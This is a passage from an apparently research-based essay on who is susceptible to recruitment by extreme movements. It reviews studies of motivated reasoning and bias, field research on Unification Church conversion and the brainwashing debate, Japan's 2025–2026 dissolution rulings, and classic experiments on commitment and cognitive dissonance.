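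Stagnaro and colleagues designed their own study to meet that objection. They preregistered the study and used a nationally representative panel of 2,355 Americans, which one of the original researchers had already agreed was suitable. They kept the original numbers but covered five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxation.

Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics. This political bias was practically the same size at every level of numeracy, and numerate people did better whether or not they liked the answer. On gun control, the original topic, the gap was about 19 points in the less numerate half and 2 points in the more numerate half. Kahan's team found the opposite, although the reversal could be due to chance.

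The larger and better-designed study deserves more weight. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, interpret the earlier literature similarly, as evidence that numeracy helps people reach the right answer but may not affect their bias. In their own experiments, they asked participants to interpret a similar table about Muslim prayer rooms and support for extremism. Explaining how to do the arithmetic hardly reduced the bias, but adding percentages to the table reduced it substantially. People may rely on their politics mainly when the evidence is hard to check. If so, a doctrine that takes months to check leaves its believers more room for bias than one they could check in an afternoon.

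### Prior beliefs

Even if numerate people really are more divided on some topics, that wouldn't show that they were twisting the evidence to suit their side. *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) points out that people on opposite sides of politics also start with different beliefs about the facts. When a liberal doubts a table showing that a gun ban failed, she may be protecting her standing among liberals, or she may have read several studies that found the opposite. Random assignment doesn't solve this, because researchers can randomise which table people see but not what they already believe. *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, by the same three psychologists, makes a similar criticism of standard research designs.

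Using prior beliefs in this way can be reasonable, even when it leaves two people far apart after reading the same report. Suppose someone is 90% confident that bans reduce crime, and a source that is right 70% of the time reports that they don't. The chance that bans reduce crime and the source wrongly reports otherwise is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. The chance that bans don't reduce crime and the source correctly reports this is 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. After reading the report, this person should still be about 79% confident (0.27 ÷ 0.34) that bans reduce crime. Someone who started at 10% should drop to about 5%.

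Kahan's participants only had to say what the table showed, so their beliefs about gun control should have been irrelevant. But beliefs can affect which answers a person checks. An accountant adds up a column again if the total surprises her, but not if it looks right. She will therefore catch more of the errors that produce surprising totals, even though she isn't protecting her identity.

According to *Reasoning about climate change*, one earlier correlational study found that the link between cognitive sophistication and partisan bias disappeared after controlling for beliefs about the climate. More reflective people instead gave more weight to their prior beliefs. When Stagnaro and colleagues controlled for prior beliefs, the effect of political identity fell only from 9.3 to 8.1 points. So some motivated reasoning probably remains, but it seems to affect people of high and low ability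 about equally.

If able people do rely more heavily on what they already believe, the source of those beliefs matters a great deal. *Analytic Thinking and Political Orientation in the Corona Crisis* describes American survey data in which partisan differences over COVID-19 were larger among more cognitively sophisticated people. Most of these differences disappeared when the researchers accounted for which media people trusted. A recruit who has spent a year reading only his movement's books might likewise reason well and still reach terrible conclusions, because nearly all his premises are false.

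This dispute continues. A recent review, *From political to democratic sophistication*, still concludes that politically sophisticated people are especially prone to motivated reasoning. But political sophistication includes knowledge of politics, and people who know a lot about politics usually have strong views already. Their bias may come from those views rather than from their ability.

### One-sided reasoning and the bias blind spot

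Psychologists also study "myside bias", the tendency to judge and produce arguments in favour of one's own opinion. Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak reviewed this work in *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (2013) and concluded that the size of the bias has very little to do with intelligence. This counts against both the popular view that intelligence makes people fairer to the other side and the popular view that it makes them less fair.

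Intelligence also does not make people aware of their own biases. The "bias blind spot" is the tendency to see bias in other people more readily than in oneself. To measure it, researchers describe a common bias and ask participants to rate how prone to it they are and how prone the average person is. The difference between the two ratings is the blind spot. *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot* (West, Meserve and Stanovich, 2012) found that people with higher cognitive ability had, if anything, slightly larger blind spots.

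The participants who thought they were less biased than other people did no better at avoiding the biases in question. A later study, *Bias Blind Spot* (Scopelliti and colleagues, 2015), found that the blind spot was largely separate from intelligence, which casts doubt on the claim that clever people have larger ones. It also found that people with large blind spots were more likely to ignore advice. That could matter in recruitment, because a student who is sure that nobody could manipulate her has little reason to listen to a worried friend. Neither study tested whether people with large blind spots are easier to recruit.

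### Thinking styles that seem to protect

How people use their intelligence may matter more than how much of it they have. Marin, Lindeman and Svedholm-Häkkinen (2024), in *Susceptibility to poor arguments*, asked 1,325 Finns to rate 50 fallacious arguments about cannabis, euthanasia, genetically modified food, immigration and nuclear power. One of them opposed nuclear power on the grounds that it is unnatural to split atomic nuclei by force. Participants also answered questions about how they think. These are the correlations with how well justified they found the fallacies:

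| Measure | Correlation with accepting fallacies |
|---|---|
| Scientific reasoning | −0.39 |
| Actively open-minded thinking (willingness to revise views on good evidence) | −0.38 |
| Cognitive reflection (resisting a tempting wrong answer) | −0.29 |
| Enjoyment of effortful thinking | −0.24 |
| Trust in intuition | +0.27 |

These correlations are moderate, and several are larger than any that the surveys of radical attitudes found for education. But participants' own opinions mattered too, and often more. The more people favoured a proposal, the worse they rated fallacious arguments against it, with correlations between −0.47 and −0.61 depending on the topic. The participants, many of whom came from university mailing lists, had also been told to be objective and judge only the quality of the arguments, which recruiters don't ask people to do.

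Reflective thinkers also tend to believe fewer conspiracy theories. The meta-analysis *Reflective Thinking Predicts Lower Conspiracy Beliefs* (Yelbuz, Madan and Alper, 2022) found a correlation of about −0.19 between reflective thinking and conspiracy belief. This accounts for just under 4% of the differences in belief between people, so many reflective people must still believe in conspiracies.

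*Pro‐Science Beliefs* notes that on a few scientific issues, including climate change and evolution, the most reflective partisans disagree the most. *Beliefs About COVID-19 in Canada, the United Kingdom, and the United States* warns against generalising from so few issues, and cites recent work that found very little evidence that sophisticated people are more hostile to science.

In *Cognitive Inflexibility Predicts Extremist Attitudes* (2019), Leor Zmigrod, Peter Rentfrow and Trevor Robbins measured flexibility partly with a card-sorting test. Participants work out the rule for sorting the cards, then the rule changes without warning, and inflexible people keep using the old one for longer. Inflexible participants were more willing to endorse violence for their national group and to say they would die for it. In *The Partisan Mind* (2020), the same researchers found that strong partisans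 of both main American parties were less flexible than people with weaker party attachments.

Because these tests don't ask about politics, participants can't easily shape their answers to look reasonable. But the participants were members of the public, not members of violent groups, and the studies can't show whether inflexibility came before strong partisanship, since years of partisanship might make people less flexible. Flexibility is also different from intelligence. A brilliant specialist may be slow to drop a rule that has always worked, and the mindset that Gambetta and Hertog attributed to engineers, if it exists, would combine high ability with a dislike of uncertainty.

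### People who act on arguments they can't refute

In his essay "Epistemic Learned Helplessness", the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander suggested a different reason why some intelligent people might be at risk. He describes reading the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky, who claimed that planets had nearly collided with the Earth in ancient times. He was convinced by Velikovsky, then by the critics, and then by the replies to the critics. Alexander decided that in fields he didn't know well, finding an argument convincing was almost no evidence that it was true. He thinks most people are protected because they dismiss such arguments, and he treats terrorists as an extreme case of people who don't.

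His argument can be set out in five steps:

1. A skilled arguer can make a false claim as convincing to a non-expert as a true one.
2. A non-expert who can't refute an argument therefore has little reason to believe it.
3. Most people don't act on arguments just because they can't refute them.
4. A minority do, often intelligent people who have learned to trust their own reasoning.
5. That minority is at special risk of being argued into something terrible.

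Skilled arguers can probably do this on unfamiliar subjects, but not with every bad argument. The Finnish participants were mostly unimpressed by the fallacies, rating them an average of 2.32 on a scale from 1 (very poorly justified) to 5 (very well justified). But those were single sentences on familiar topics, and a long book by a determined author is much harder to judge.

Even people who are fairly good at judging arguments have good reason to distrust their own conviction that a radical doctrine is true. Suppose only one in a hundred radical doctrines is true, and a reader finds 90% of the true ones and 60% of the false ones convincing. Out of 10,000 such doctrines, she will be convinced by 90 true ones and 5,940 false ones, so a doctrine that convinces her has about a 1.5% chance of being true. These numbers are invented, but she would have to be far better at spotting false doctrines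 before her conviction justified drastic action.

Indirect evidence suggests that people often fail to act on what convinces them. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?*, pooled 47 experiments and found that medium-to-large changes in people's intentions produced only small-to-medium changes in their behaviour. Most of this research concerned everyday behaviour such as exercise, and it doesn't show why people failed to follow through. They may have been sensibly suspicious of clever arguments, or they may have lacked time.

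The claim about who makes up the minority is the weakest part of Alexander's argument. He supports it with examples rather than measurements, and other evidence counts against it. Rhodes and Wood found that intelligent people yielded less on average, and in the Finnish results, the people most willing to revise their views on good evidence were among the hardest to fool. Alexander could fairly reply that willingness to follow good evidence is different from willingness to follow any argument one can't answer. But the second trait would then need its own test, and it would have to predict joining among people of equal ability.

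People who act on arguments, if they exist, are at special risk only from movements that recruit by argument. The vet who joined Aum after reading its leader's book might be one of them, but a student who joined because her boyfriend had would not. The same trait might also lead someone to give a large part of his income to charity, or to leave a movement as soon as he heard a good rebuttal. People remember the ones who became terrorists, which makes the trait look more dangerous than it may be. Alexander's argument therefore plausibly explains why some recruits joined, but it is not evidence that clever people as a group are easier to recruit.

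Intelligence protects people against some messages, especially weak arguments that they can understand and have no wish to believe. It gives little protection against bias towards their own side, and a message that only intelligent people can follow may persuade more of them than of other people. But nobody has established that intelligent people are more susceptible to persuasion in general, and the most direct evidence suggests that they are somewhat less so.

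## What researchers saw when they watched recruitment

A few researchers have followed people as they encountered a real movement and counted who joined, who did not, and who joined but later left. By contrast, most of the volunteers in the reasoning experiments had probably never met a recruiter.

The group they studied most closely was the Unification Church, which the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon founded in Seoul in 1954. Its members, often called Moonies, believed that Moon was the messiah. The sociologist Eileen Barker, in *The Unification Church* (2018), describes Western converts who were disproportionately young, middle-class and well educated. They gave up promising futures to spend long hours raising money and recruiting on the street, and many married a partner Moon had chosen for them, whom they had only just met. The church isn't a clear case of a destructive movement, because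 it is not known for killing and people disagree about whether it gravely abused its members. But it demanded a great deal of its members and let researchers in, which violent groups rarely do.

### Seven conditions for conversion

Lofland and Stark (1965), in *Becoming a World-Saver*, studied 21 of the church's earliest converts in America. They observed the group from early 1962 to mid-1963, and also interviewed relatives, workmates and people who had taken an interest without joining. They concluded that a full conversion needed seven conditions:

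1. Tension: the person has felt badly frustrated about something for a long time.
2. A religious outlook: they look for a religious solution, not a psychiatric or political one.
3. Seeking: they have found ordinary churches inadequate and are searching for something better.
4. A turning point: they meet the group just as a job, a course or some other part of their life is ending.
5. Ties inside the group: they have or form a close emotional bond with a member.
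6. Weak ties outside it: nobody else is close enough to hold them back.
7. Intensive contact: they spend time with committed members every day.

The first six were enough to produce a "verbal convert", who sincerely professed the doctrine but did little about it. Producing a "total convert", who put their life at the group's disposal, also required the seventh.

The most intellectual of the converts, whom Lofland and Stark call Lester, had left a Lutheran seminary for graduate work in linguistics and won a Woodrow Wilson fellowship. He had visions, believed he would revive the church single-handed, and had tried spiritualist groups but found them too mundane. He had many acquaintances but no close friends. Then he met the group's missionary, a middle-aged former professor, became strongly attached to her and turned his life over to her. Weeks later he admitted that he still hadn't reconciled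 the doctrine with his intellect, but said she was helping him close the holes he had found in it. Lester was evidently able to find the holes, but by then he was looking for ways to fill them, as one would expect of motivated reasoning.

Other converts also grew fond of members while they still found the doctrine doubtful or even bizarre. Lofland and Stark wrote that "final conversion was coming to accept the opinions of one's friends."

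Lofland and Stark's model has a serious weakness because they built it from the same converts it was meant to explain, and had full information on only 15 of them. Some of its conditions are also common, since many people are frustrated and every final-year student is at a turning point. They described some people who met several conditions but didn't convert, including a newly married student who gave up the group for his wife although he still thought its message was probably true. But they didn't count how many non-converts met the first four conditions, so they couldn't show that those conditions predicted conversion.

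Some of the evidence also came from converts' stories about their earlier lives. In *The sociology of conversion narratives*, McKinnon asks how sociologists can use such a story to explain a conversion when the conversion has changed how the person tells it. For example, a convert who believes she has been saved will naturally remember her earlier life as one in which she needed saving.

Later researchers tested the model on other groups. Snow and Phillips, in *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model* (1980), compared it with their own study of an American Buddhist movement and found good support only for ties inside the group and intensive contact. Greil and Rudy, in *What Have We Learned from Process Models*, reached a similar conclusion from ten case studies. Lofland later maintained that he had never meant the model for wider use, according to Breschel in the *Encyclopedia of Religion and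 Society*. The first three conditions are therefore best treated as a description of one small group in the early 1960s.

### How many people the workshops won over

By the 1970s the church was recruiting through residential workshops, and newspapers and worried parents were saying it brainwashed guests. Barker became curious when she met a member called Matthew, who had a good history degree from Cambridge. In *Stepping out of the Ivory Tower* (Barker, 2011), she says she took about two years to arrange a study on her own terms, with independent funding and a complete list of British members to sample at random. Her interviews usually lasted eight hours or more, and she lived in the church's centres for days or weeks at a time.

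She also tracked more than 1,000 people who had agreed to attend a workshop in the London area in 1979. Ninety percent of them did not join, and most of those who joined left voluntarily within two years. According to a review of her book in The Spectator (1984), 10% of workshop guests joined for more than a week, and 4% were full-time members two years later.

Many people visited a centre but never got as far as a workshop. According to Wikipedia's *The Making of a Moonie*, fewer than one in 200 of those who visited a centre were still in the movement two years later. Put together, and rounded to 1,000 workshop guests, these figures give a complete recruitment funnel:

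| Stage | People | Share of the previous stage | Share of all visitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visited a centre | 8,000 | – | 100% |
| Attended a workshop | 1,000 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Joined for more than a week | 100 | 10% | 1.25% |
| Full-time member two years later | 40 | 40% | 0.5% |

The number of visitors is an estimate calculated from the number who stayed. If the 40 people who stayed were one in 200 of the visitors, there were 40 × 200 = 8,000 visitors. The true share was below one in 200, so there were more than 8,000. The calculation assumes that everyone who stayed had been to a workshop.

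Of the 1,000 workshop guests, 900 didn't join, and 60 of the 100 who did had left within two years, so people could both resist the workshops and recover from their effects. The rapid turnover also helps explain why the public thought the church was enormous. When Barker said on the radio that Britain had fewer than 150 Moonies, indignant listeners called in, including one who knew of hundreds of people who had joined. Barker and that listener could both have been right, because most people who joined didn't stay.

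The funnel doesn't show how much the workshops changed anyone's mind. The guests had already agreed to spend a weekend with the group, so they were more interested than most people. To measure the workshop's effect, a researcher would have had to invite a random half of the interested people and give the rest a plain description of the church. Barker's figures are consistent with either a small effect or a large one. The workshop would have gained the church only 20 members per 1,000 guests if 80 in 1,000 had joined after reading the description, but 95 if only 5 had.

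The American psychiatrist Marc Galanter ran a similar but smaller study, *Psychological induction into the large-group* (1980). He gave psychological tests to guests during a 21-day sequence of workshops that began with a weekend. Barker puts the number of guests at 104. After the weekend 71% of them (about 74) left, about 21 stayed longer but then dropped out, and only 9% (about 9) eventually joined. The 9% is very close to Barker's 10%, although with so few people the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 16%.

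Galanter's tests show how these groups differed. The people who carried on after the weekend felt closer to the group and accepted more of its creed than those who left. Among those who carried on, the people who eventually joined felt no closer to the group and believed no more of its creed than those who later dropped out, but the joiners had weaker personal ties outside it. Belief and friendliness may therefore have kept people coming, while ties to family and friends at home may have determined who joined. This matches Lofland and Stark's sixth condition, which Galanter measured in dropouts as well as converts. However, the comparison is limited because it depends on about nine joiners.

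### Friends and acquaintances

The church's first American members were practically a chain of acquaintances. The missionary befriended a housewife, whom Lofland and Stark call Bertha. Bertha spent much of her time with two neighbours, Minnie Mae and Alice, who both joined. Alice's husband, Merwin, joined too, followed by his workmate Elmer.

In their 1980 paper "Networks of Faith", Stark and another sociologist, William Sims Bainbridge, looked for the same pattern elsewhere. They reported that when Mormon missionaries in Washington State knocked on strangers' doors, about one contact in 1,000 ended in conversion, compared with about half when the missionaries first met someone in the home of that person's Mormon friend or relative.

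That is a 500-fold difference, but friendship can't account for all of it. Mormons invite missionaries to meet friends who have already shown an interest, perhaps after months of conversation, so much of the persuading may be over before the missionaries arrive. A stranger who answers the door has had no such preparation. Even so, the figures suggest that members do most of the recruiting, among people they know, and that the missionaries mainly finish it.

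The sociologist Doug McAdam found a better comparison group in a movement that was not destructive. In the summer of 1964, American civil rights organisations took hundreds of volunteers, most of them white students from northern universities, to Mississippi to register Black voters. Local white supremacists murdered three workers in the first days of the project, known as Freedom Summer. McAdam found the original application forms and compared 720 people who went with 239 who withdrew after being accepted.

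The applicants filled in the forms beforehand, so their experience of that summer couldn't have affected their answers. Those who went and those who stayed at home were about equally committed to the cause, but those who went belonged to more organisations, had done more civil rights work and knew more of the other volunteers. Someone whose friends were going had company and encouragement, and would have had to explain to them why she was staying at home.

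In both McAdam's study and Galanter's, everyone still involved was already sympathetic, and personal ties distinguished those who went through with it better than belief did. But brave people may also choose brave friends, so some of the volunteers with friends in Mississippi might have gone without them. Ties can also keep people from joining. Galanter's late dropouts seem to have had people outside the church who mattered to them, which probably protected them.

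Friendship networks may also explain why the church's membership changed. Lofland and Stark's converts were mostly from small towns and the lower middle class, and only some had been to college. Barker's British members, recruited a decade or more later, were much better educated. The doctrine was largely the same, so the change probably depended more on whom the recruiters met than on who found the doctrine plausible.

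### What recruiters did

Recruiters usually began with warmth. According to The Spectator, the church's hosts never left guests alone and gave them a lot of flattering attention. Someone in Liverpool told Barker that she had a beautiful nose, and someone in San Francisco gave her a rose as the "beautiful person of the weekend". Some of this was salesmanship, but many members no doubt liked their guests and believed they were saving them. The friendliness gave people a reason to come back that didn't depend on whether Moon was the messiah.

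Many recruiters also put off saying who they were. In Lofland and Stark's time, members found most of their recruits by going to other groups' religious meetings and pretending to be seekers. The New York Review of Books describes a recruit in California called Chris, who became a full-time member barely six weeks after his first dinner with the group. The group waited until he had proved sincere and obedient before telling him that God had sent a new messiah, a Korean businessman. By then he had learned a doctrine called "heavenly deception" and was selling flowers in Berkeley, telling buyers that the money was for deprived children. Galanter later wrote that about half of the church's new American members in the early 1970s had joined through deception.

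This is manipulation by deception, and the delay also gives friendships time to form. A student who would have walked away from a stranger preaching about Moon may hear the same message six weeks later from the people she now lives with.

Recruits heard less from people who might disagree. At the workshops Galanter observed, leaders discouraged talk that strayed from the theme and placed enough members in each small discussion group to control it. Barker recalls that at Camp K, a workshop site in California, staff asked guests to recount their dreams before breakfast and then told them what the dreams really meant. Recruits sometimes isolated themselves, too. One of Lofland and Stark's converts, a German immigrant who was devoted to his mother, didn't write to her about the group until months after he had accepted its teaching. The doctrine could also turn criticism into encouragement. A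 soldier whose mother called him a fanatic was deeply hurt, but decided that he now understood a little of the rejection his master had suffered.

Finally, recruiters asked for a little more each time. A guest might agree to dinner, then a weekend, then a longer workshop, then moving in, then working full-time. The German immigrant's older sister held out for about 11 months before she gave up her apartment for the group's communal house. Within two months of moving in, she went from lukewarm belief to complete dedication, and she later returned to Germany as a missionary. Each step may have caused the next, but people who agree to a second weekend also tend to be those who enjoyed the first. Experiments that assign small requests at random are needed to separate the two explanations.

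The anthropologist Galanti (1984) was strongly influenced by a three-day workshop at Camp K, even though she attended under an assumed identity and was looking out for brainwashing techniques. *Brainwashing and the Moonies* reports that she didn't find the techniques she expected, but a subtler process of socialisation that looked ordinary. In *The Road Not Taken*, The Harvard Crimson quoted an Ivy League student who had recently left the church. He thought its only difficulty with Harvard and MIT students was getting to meet them, and said that once it had hold of one, "he will go just as fast as anyone." That is one ex-member's impression, and nobody has published separate figures for how such students moved through the stages of recruitment.

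### Gradual teaching in a violent movement

The political scientist Quintan Wiktorowicz studied a more dangerous group, Al-Muhajiroun, in *Radical Islam Rising* (2005). This British Islamist organisation called for an Islamic state, and people who had been involved with it later took part in terrorist attacks. Vridar's *How Minds Are Opened to Extremist Views* (2016) summarises his account, in which recruitment begins with a "cognitive opening", when something makes a person willing to consider ideas they would normally dismiss. Most people who get this far soon decide the message is wrong. A few look for religious answers, and some of those come to see the group's teacher as a credible authority. Fewer still commit, after a period of teaching that Wiktorowicz calls "culturing".

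Much of this resembles Lofland and Stark's funnel, but Wiktorowicz gives the content of the teaching a larger role. Put simply, the lessons led a student through these steps:

1. God alone has the right to make laws.
2. A Muslim who hopes for paradise must obey all of God's law.
3. That law requires him to work openly for an Islamic state.
4. His own salvation therefore depends on his activism.

A newcomer would probably balk at the fourth claim if he heard it first, but after months of classes it seems to follow from what he already believes. Wiktorowicz uses this to explain why people accepted such high risks. An activist who is convinced that he will lose paradise if he does nothing is acting in what he sees as his own interest.

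However, Wiktorowicz mostly learned about recruitment from people who had stayed, and they had reason to describe their commitment as the result of careful thought. He had no group like Galanter's late dropouts, so he could not tell whether people with the same beliefs also left.

### Did the recruits have a choice?

In November 1978 more than 900 followers of the American preacher Jim Jones died at Jonestown, their settlement in Guyana, most of them after drinking cyanide. Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, describes how the deaths won new sympathy for the idea that cults brainwash their members. Parents were paying "deprogrammers" to kidnap their adult children and hold them until they renounced their faith, and this practice was much easier to defend if the children had never freely chosen that faith.

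The scholarly case that brainwashing exists began with studies of communist China. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese who had been through "thought reform", a programme of confession, criticism and study intended to remake their beliefs. In 1961 he listed eight features of such programmes, including control of all communication, constant confession, and a special vocabulary that cuts off argument. The psychologist Edgar Schein, who studied American prisoners of the Chinese, described a process of "coercive persuasion" that broke down a prisoner's view of himself, offered a new one, and rewarded him for keeping it.

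The psychologist Margaret Singer, who had treated many former cult members, argued that new religious groups achieved similar results without imprisoning anyone. They approached people at vulnerable times, hid their purpose, controlled whom recruits talked to and made them dependent on the group. She believed the combination mattered because each technique weakened a person's ability to resist the next.

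Barker's main argument against mind control was that it couldn't adequately explain membership when, by her figures, nine guests in ten refused to join and most joiners soon left. The psychologist Dick Anthony pointed out that Lifton and Schein, whose work the theory was built on, had studied captives and found that most complied outwardly without any lasting change of belief. If months in a Chinese prison usually didn't change people's beliefs lastingly, it made little sense to claim that a weekend of singing and lectures did.

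Richardson, in *A critique of brainwashing claims*, argues that several groups benefit from the brainwashing explanation. Former members can say that they weren't responsible for joining, parents can say that they didn't fail their children, and rival religious leaders get an argument against a competitor. The movement takes all the blame and is usually too weak politically to object. These benefits are a good reason to examine the claim carefully, but they don't show that it is false.

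Both sides also had trouble with their samples. Supporters of the brainwashing theory relied heavily on former members, particularly those who had been deprogrammed, who Barker reports condemn their old groups much more strongly than those who left on their own. Researchers who worked with current members needed the groups' cooperation. Langone argues in *Research on Destructive Cults* that this could bias their samples too, and gives Galanter's studies of the Unification Church as an example. Some sociologists, including Barker, attended conferences that the church paid for, and their colleagues argued publicly about whether they should.

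Singer chaired a task force that wrote a report on deceptive and indirect persuasion. In 1987 a board of the American Psychological Association declined to endorse the report because it thought the work lacked scientific rigour. The board also said it didn't have enough information to take a position on the subject itself.

The refusal and exit rates rule out a technique that works on almost anyone, but not manipulation, which depends on how a method works rather than how often it succeeds. A fraudulent email that fools one reader in 1,000 is still fraudulent. And 4% isn't obviously a low success rate when success means giving up one's career, savings and choice of spouse. So Barker was right that the workshops didn't overpower people, and Singer was right that some recruiters deceived and isolated them.

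In the late 1990s, the sociologist Benjamin Zablocki defended the concept of brainwashing by arguing that it explains little about why people join and much more about why committed members stay. He thought intense pressure from a group can make the thought of leaving so painful that a member feels unable to go, even if nobody is physically stopping him. Zablocki called this a high exit cost. On this account, the 90% who turned down the church aren't evidence against brainwashing, because they never went through the process.

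CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, lists several obvious obstacles to leaving a group. Members may have cut off their friends, handed over their money and come to depend on the group for work and housing, and admitting to having been wrong about a major decision is humiliating. CREST also says that leaving extremist groups voluntarily is common and normal, so many people must be able to overcome these obstacles.

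Zablocki's version is more plausible than the original, because long-term members have been exposed to far more pressure than weekend guests. It is also harder to test, because of another selection effect. People who fit the group poorly leave first, so those who remain after ten years will be unusually devoted even if the group has done nothing to them. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to measure members' attachment soon after they joined, and then see whether equally attached members are more likely to stay in groups that apply more pressure.

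### The Japanese rulings

Japanese courts have recently ruled on the Unification Church without having to settle any of this. In July 2022 a man shot and killed former prime minister Shinzo Abe. He admitted to a grudge against the church, to which his mother had made ruinous donations, and he believed Abe had ties to it. In October 2023 the government asked the Tokyo District Court to dissolve the church, and the court issued the order in March 2025.

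The district court found that the Unification Church had taken about ¥20.4 billion from victims over some 40 years, according to The Japan News' *Tokyo High Court Upholds Unification Church Dissolution Order; Liquification Process to Begin* (2026). The church replied that about ¥18.6 billion of this, or 91%, came from settlements rather than judgments against it. It also said that it had set up a compensation committee and that there was no risk of further misconduct. The Tokyo High Court rejected its appeal on 4 March 2026, which brought the dissolution order into effect, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the order on 22 June, according to Jiji Press's *Japan Top Court Finalizes Dissolution Order for Unification Church* (2026). The order was the first in Japan to dissolve a religious group for breaches of civil law. The two earlier dissolutions, including Aum's, involved crimes by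 the groups' leaders.

The government's complaints in the case included recruitment. It said the church approached people without disclosing its identity, according to The Straits Times' *Japan high court upholds dissolution order for Unification Church* (2026). But the Supreme Court's reasons concerned donations, according to *La Cour suprême confirme la dissolution de la secte Moon au Japon* (2026). The court held that the church had systematically solicited money over a long period, causing very serious financial and psychological harm, that this was likely to continue, and that no other remedy would work. These findings do not depend on whether the donors had been brainwashed.

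The order strips the church of its legal status and tax privileges. A liquidator will use the church's assets, worth about ¥118.1 billion at the end of fiscal 2022, to compensate victims. Followers can still meet, worship and look for converts as a private association.

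## Experiments on commitment, conformity and obedience

Psychologists have run experiments to test whether graded requests, like those the Unification Church's recruiters made, lead people to agree to more. They have also tested what people do when everyone around them disagrees with them, and whether people will hurt a stranger because someone in charge asks them to. The results partly explain how a person who joined a group for harmless reasons could end up helping it to harm people.

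### Small requests

In *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966), Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser described asking Californian householders to put a large, ugly road-safety sign on their front lawns. Only 17% of those who had received no earlier request agreed. Two weeks earlier, a different person had asked another group to display a three-inch sign reading "Be a Safe Driver", and nearly all of them had agreed. Of this group, 76% accepted the large sign, according to a psychology textbook from W. W. Norton.

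That was the largest of four effects. Freedman and Fraser had first asked householders either to display a small sign or to sign a petition, in support of either safe driving or keeping California beautiful. In each of the other three groups, just under half later agreed to the big sign. Even signing a petition about scenery made people more willing to put up a big, ugly sign about driving. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who said yes to the first request came to see themselves as the kind of person who helps good causes.

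This is escalating commitment, in which small acts make larger ones more likely. The effect is usually much weaker than in the original experiment, which had only about 25 people in each group. Arthur Beaman and colleagues pooled later studies in *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research* (1983) and found a small average effect. Nearly half the studies showed no effect or one in the wrong direction. By starting with small requests, a movement therefore probably wins over a few people who would have refused if it had asked for everything at once. The large request in these experiments was merely annoying, so they don't show that people will move from harmless favours to harmful ones.

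### Costly initiation

A movement may also benefit from making it unpleasant to join. Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills tested this in *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group* (1959). They recruited 63 college women for a discussion group about sex. To get in, some had to read obscene words and explicit passages aloud to a male experimenter, some read out milder words, and the rest did neither. All then heard a deliberately dull recording about the sexual behaviour of animals, which they believed was the group's current discussion.

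The women who had been through the severe initiation gave the discussion an average score of 97.6, compared with 81.8 after the mild one and 80.2 after none. Aronson and Mills thought these women were uncomfortable at having embarrassed themselves for something worthless, and eased their discomfort by deciding the discussion was interesting. Harold Gerard and Grover Mathewson got a similar result in 1966 using electric shocks as the initiation, which suggests the effect wasn't just due to the passages arousing the women's interest in sex.

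Evidence from real groups gives the theory weaker support. In *Does Hazing Actually Increase Group Solidarity?* (2022), Aldo Cimino and Benjamin Thomas followed six sets of recruits through an American fraternity's months-long induction. They found little sign that harsher treatment made recruits feel closer to the group. Unlike Aronson and Mills, they couldn't assign the treatment at random, but the recruits they studied were joining a group they cared about.

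### Cognitive dissonance

Aronson and Mills were testing a theory from Leon Festinger's *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance* (1957). Festinger proposed that people feel discomfort when two of their beliefs clash or when they act against a belief, and that they try to reduce it by changing whatever is easiest to change. People cannot undo an act, so they often change the belief instead.

Festinger and Merrill Carlsmith published the classic demonstration in 1959. Students spent an hour on boring tasks, and the experimenter then paid some of them to tell the next person that the tasks were fun. Afterwards the students rated how enjoyable the tasks had been, from −5 to +5. The average rating was −0.05 among those paid $20 to lie and +1.35 among those paid $1. On Festinger's account, $20 was a good enough reason to lie, but students who had lied for $1 had no such excuse and came to believe what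 they had said.

If this is right, members who think they acted freely will come to believe in a movement more strongly than members it pays or forces to act. Most later experiments therefore varied how free people felt. In the standard version, called induced compliance, students write an essay in favour of something they oppose. The experimenter reminds some of them that they may refuse and tells the others to begin.

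Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, ran by far the largest test. They recruited 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries, and most of the essays argued for higher tuition fees. A third group wrote about an unrelated policy. The students then rated the fee increase from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree):

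| Essay | Average rating |
|---|---|
| For higher fees, free to refuse | 2.60 |
| For higher fees, told to write | 2.66 |
| Unrelated topic, free to refuse | 2.14 |

The reminder made students feel freer but had no detectable effect on their opinions. The difference between the first two groups was −0.03 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.04. The study's design was based on a 1983 experiment that had reported an effect of 2.40 standard deviations, with ten people in each group.

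Writing the essay did make students slightly more favourable to higher fees, by about half a point (0.26 standard deviations), but most remained firmly opposed. Dissonance may explain this change, since students who argued for the increase felt more uncomfortable and conflicted than those who wrote about something else. But the students who felt worst ended up less favourable to the increase, which is odd if discomfort changed their minds. Vaidis and colleagues acknowledge that the students may instead have persuaded themselves by thinking of reasons. Either way, a member of a movement who has to argue for its doctrine may come to believe it a little more, whether or not she volunteered. The students spent only five minutes on one essay, however, and nobody has measured the effect of preaching for a year.

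### When Prophecy Fails

Festinger's theory also owed much of its fame to a study of a real group. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife, announced that aliens had warned her of a great flood on 21 December, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. One of her most important followers, Charles Laughead, was a doctor who lost his job at Michigan State University's health centre for promoting her teachings. Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group with several paid observers, all pretending to believe.

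*When Prophecy Fails* (1956) reported that after no saucer came, Martin received a message saying that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Members who had avoided publicity now sought it eagerly. Festinger's team concluded that believers who have made sacrifices and have one another's support may respond to disproof by believing more firmly and seeking converts.

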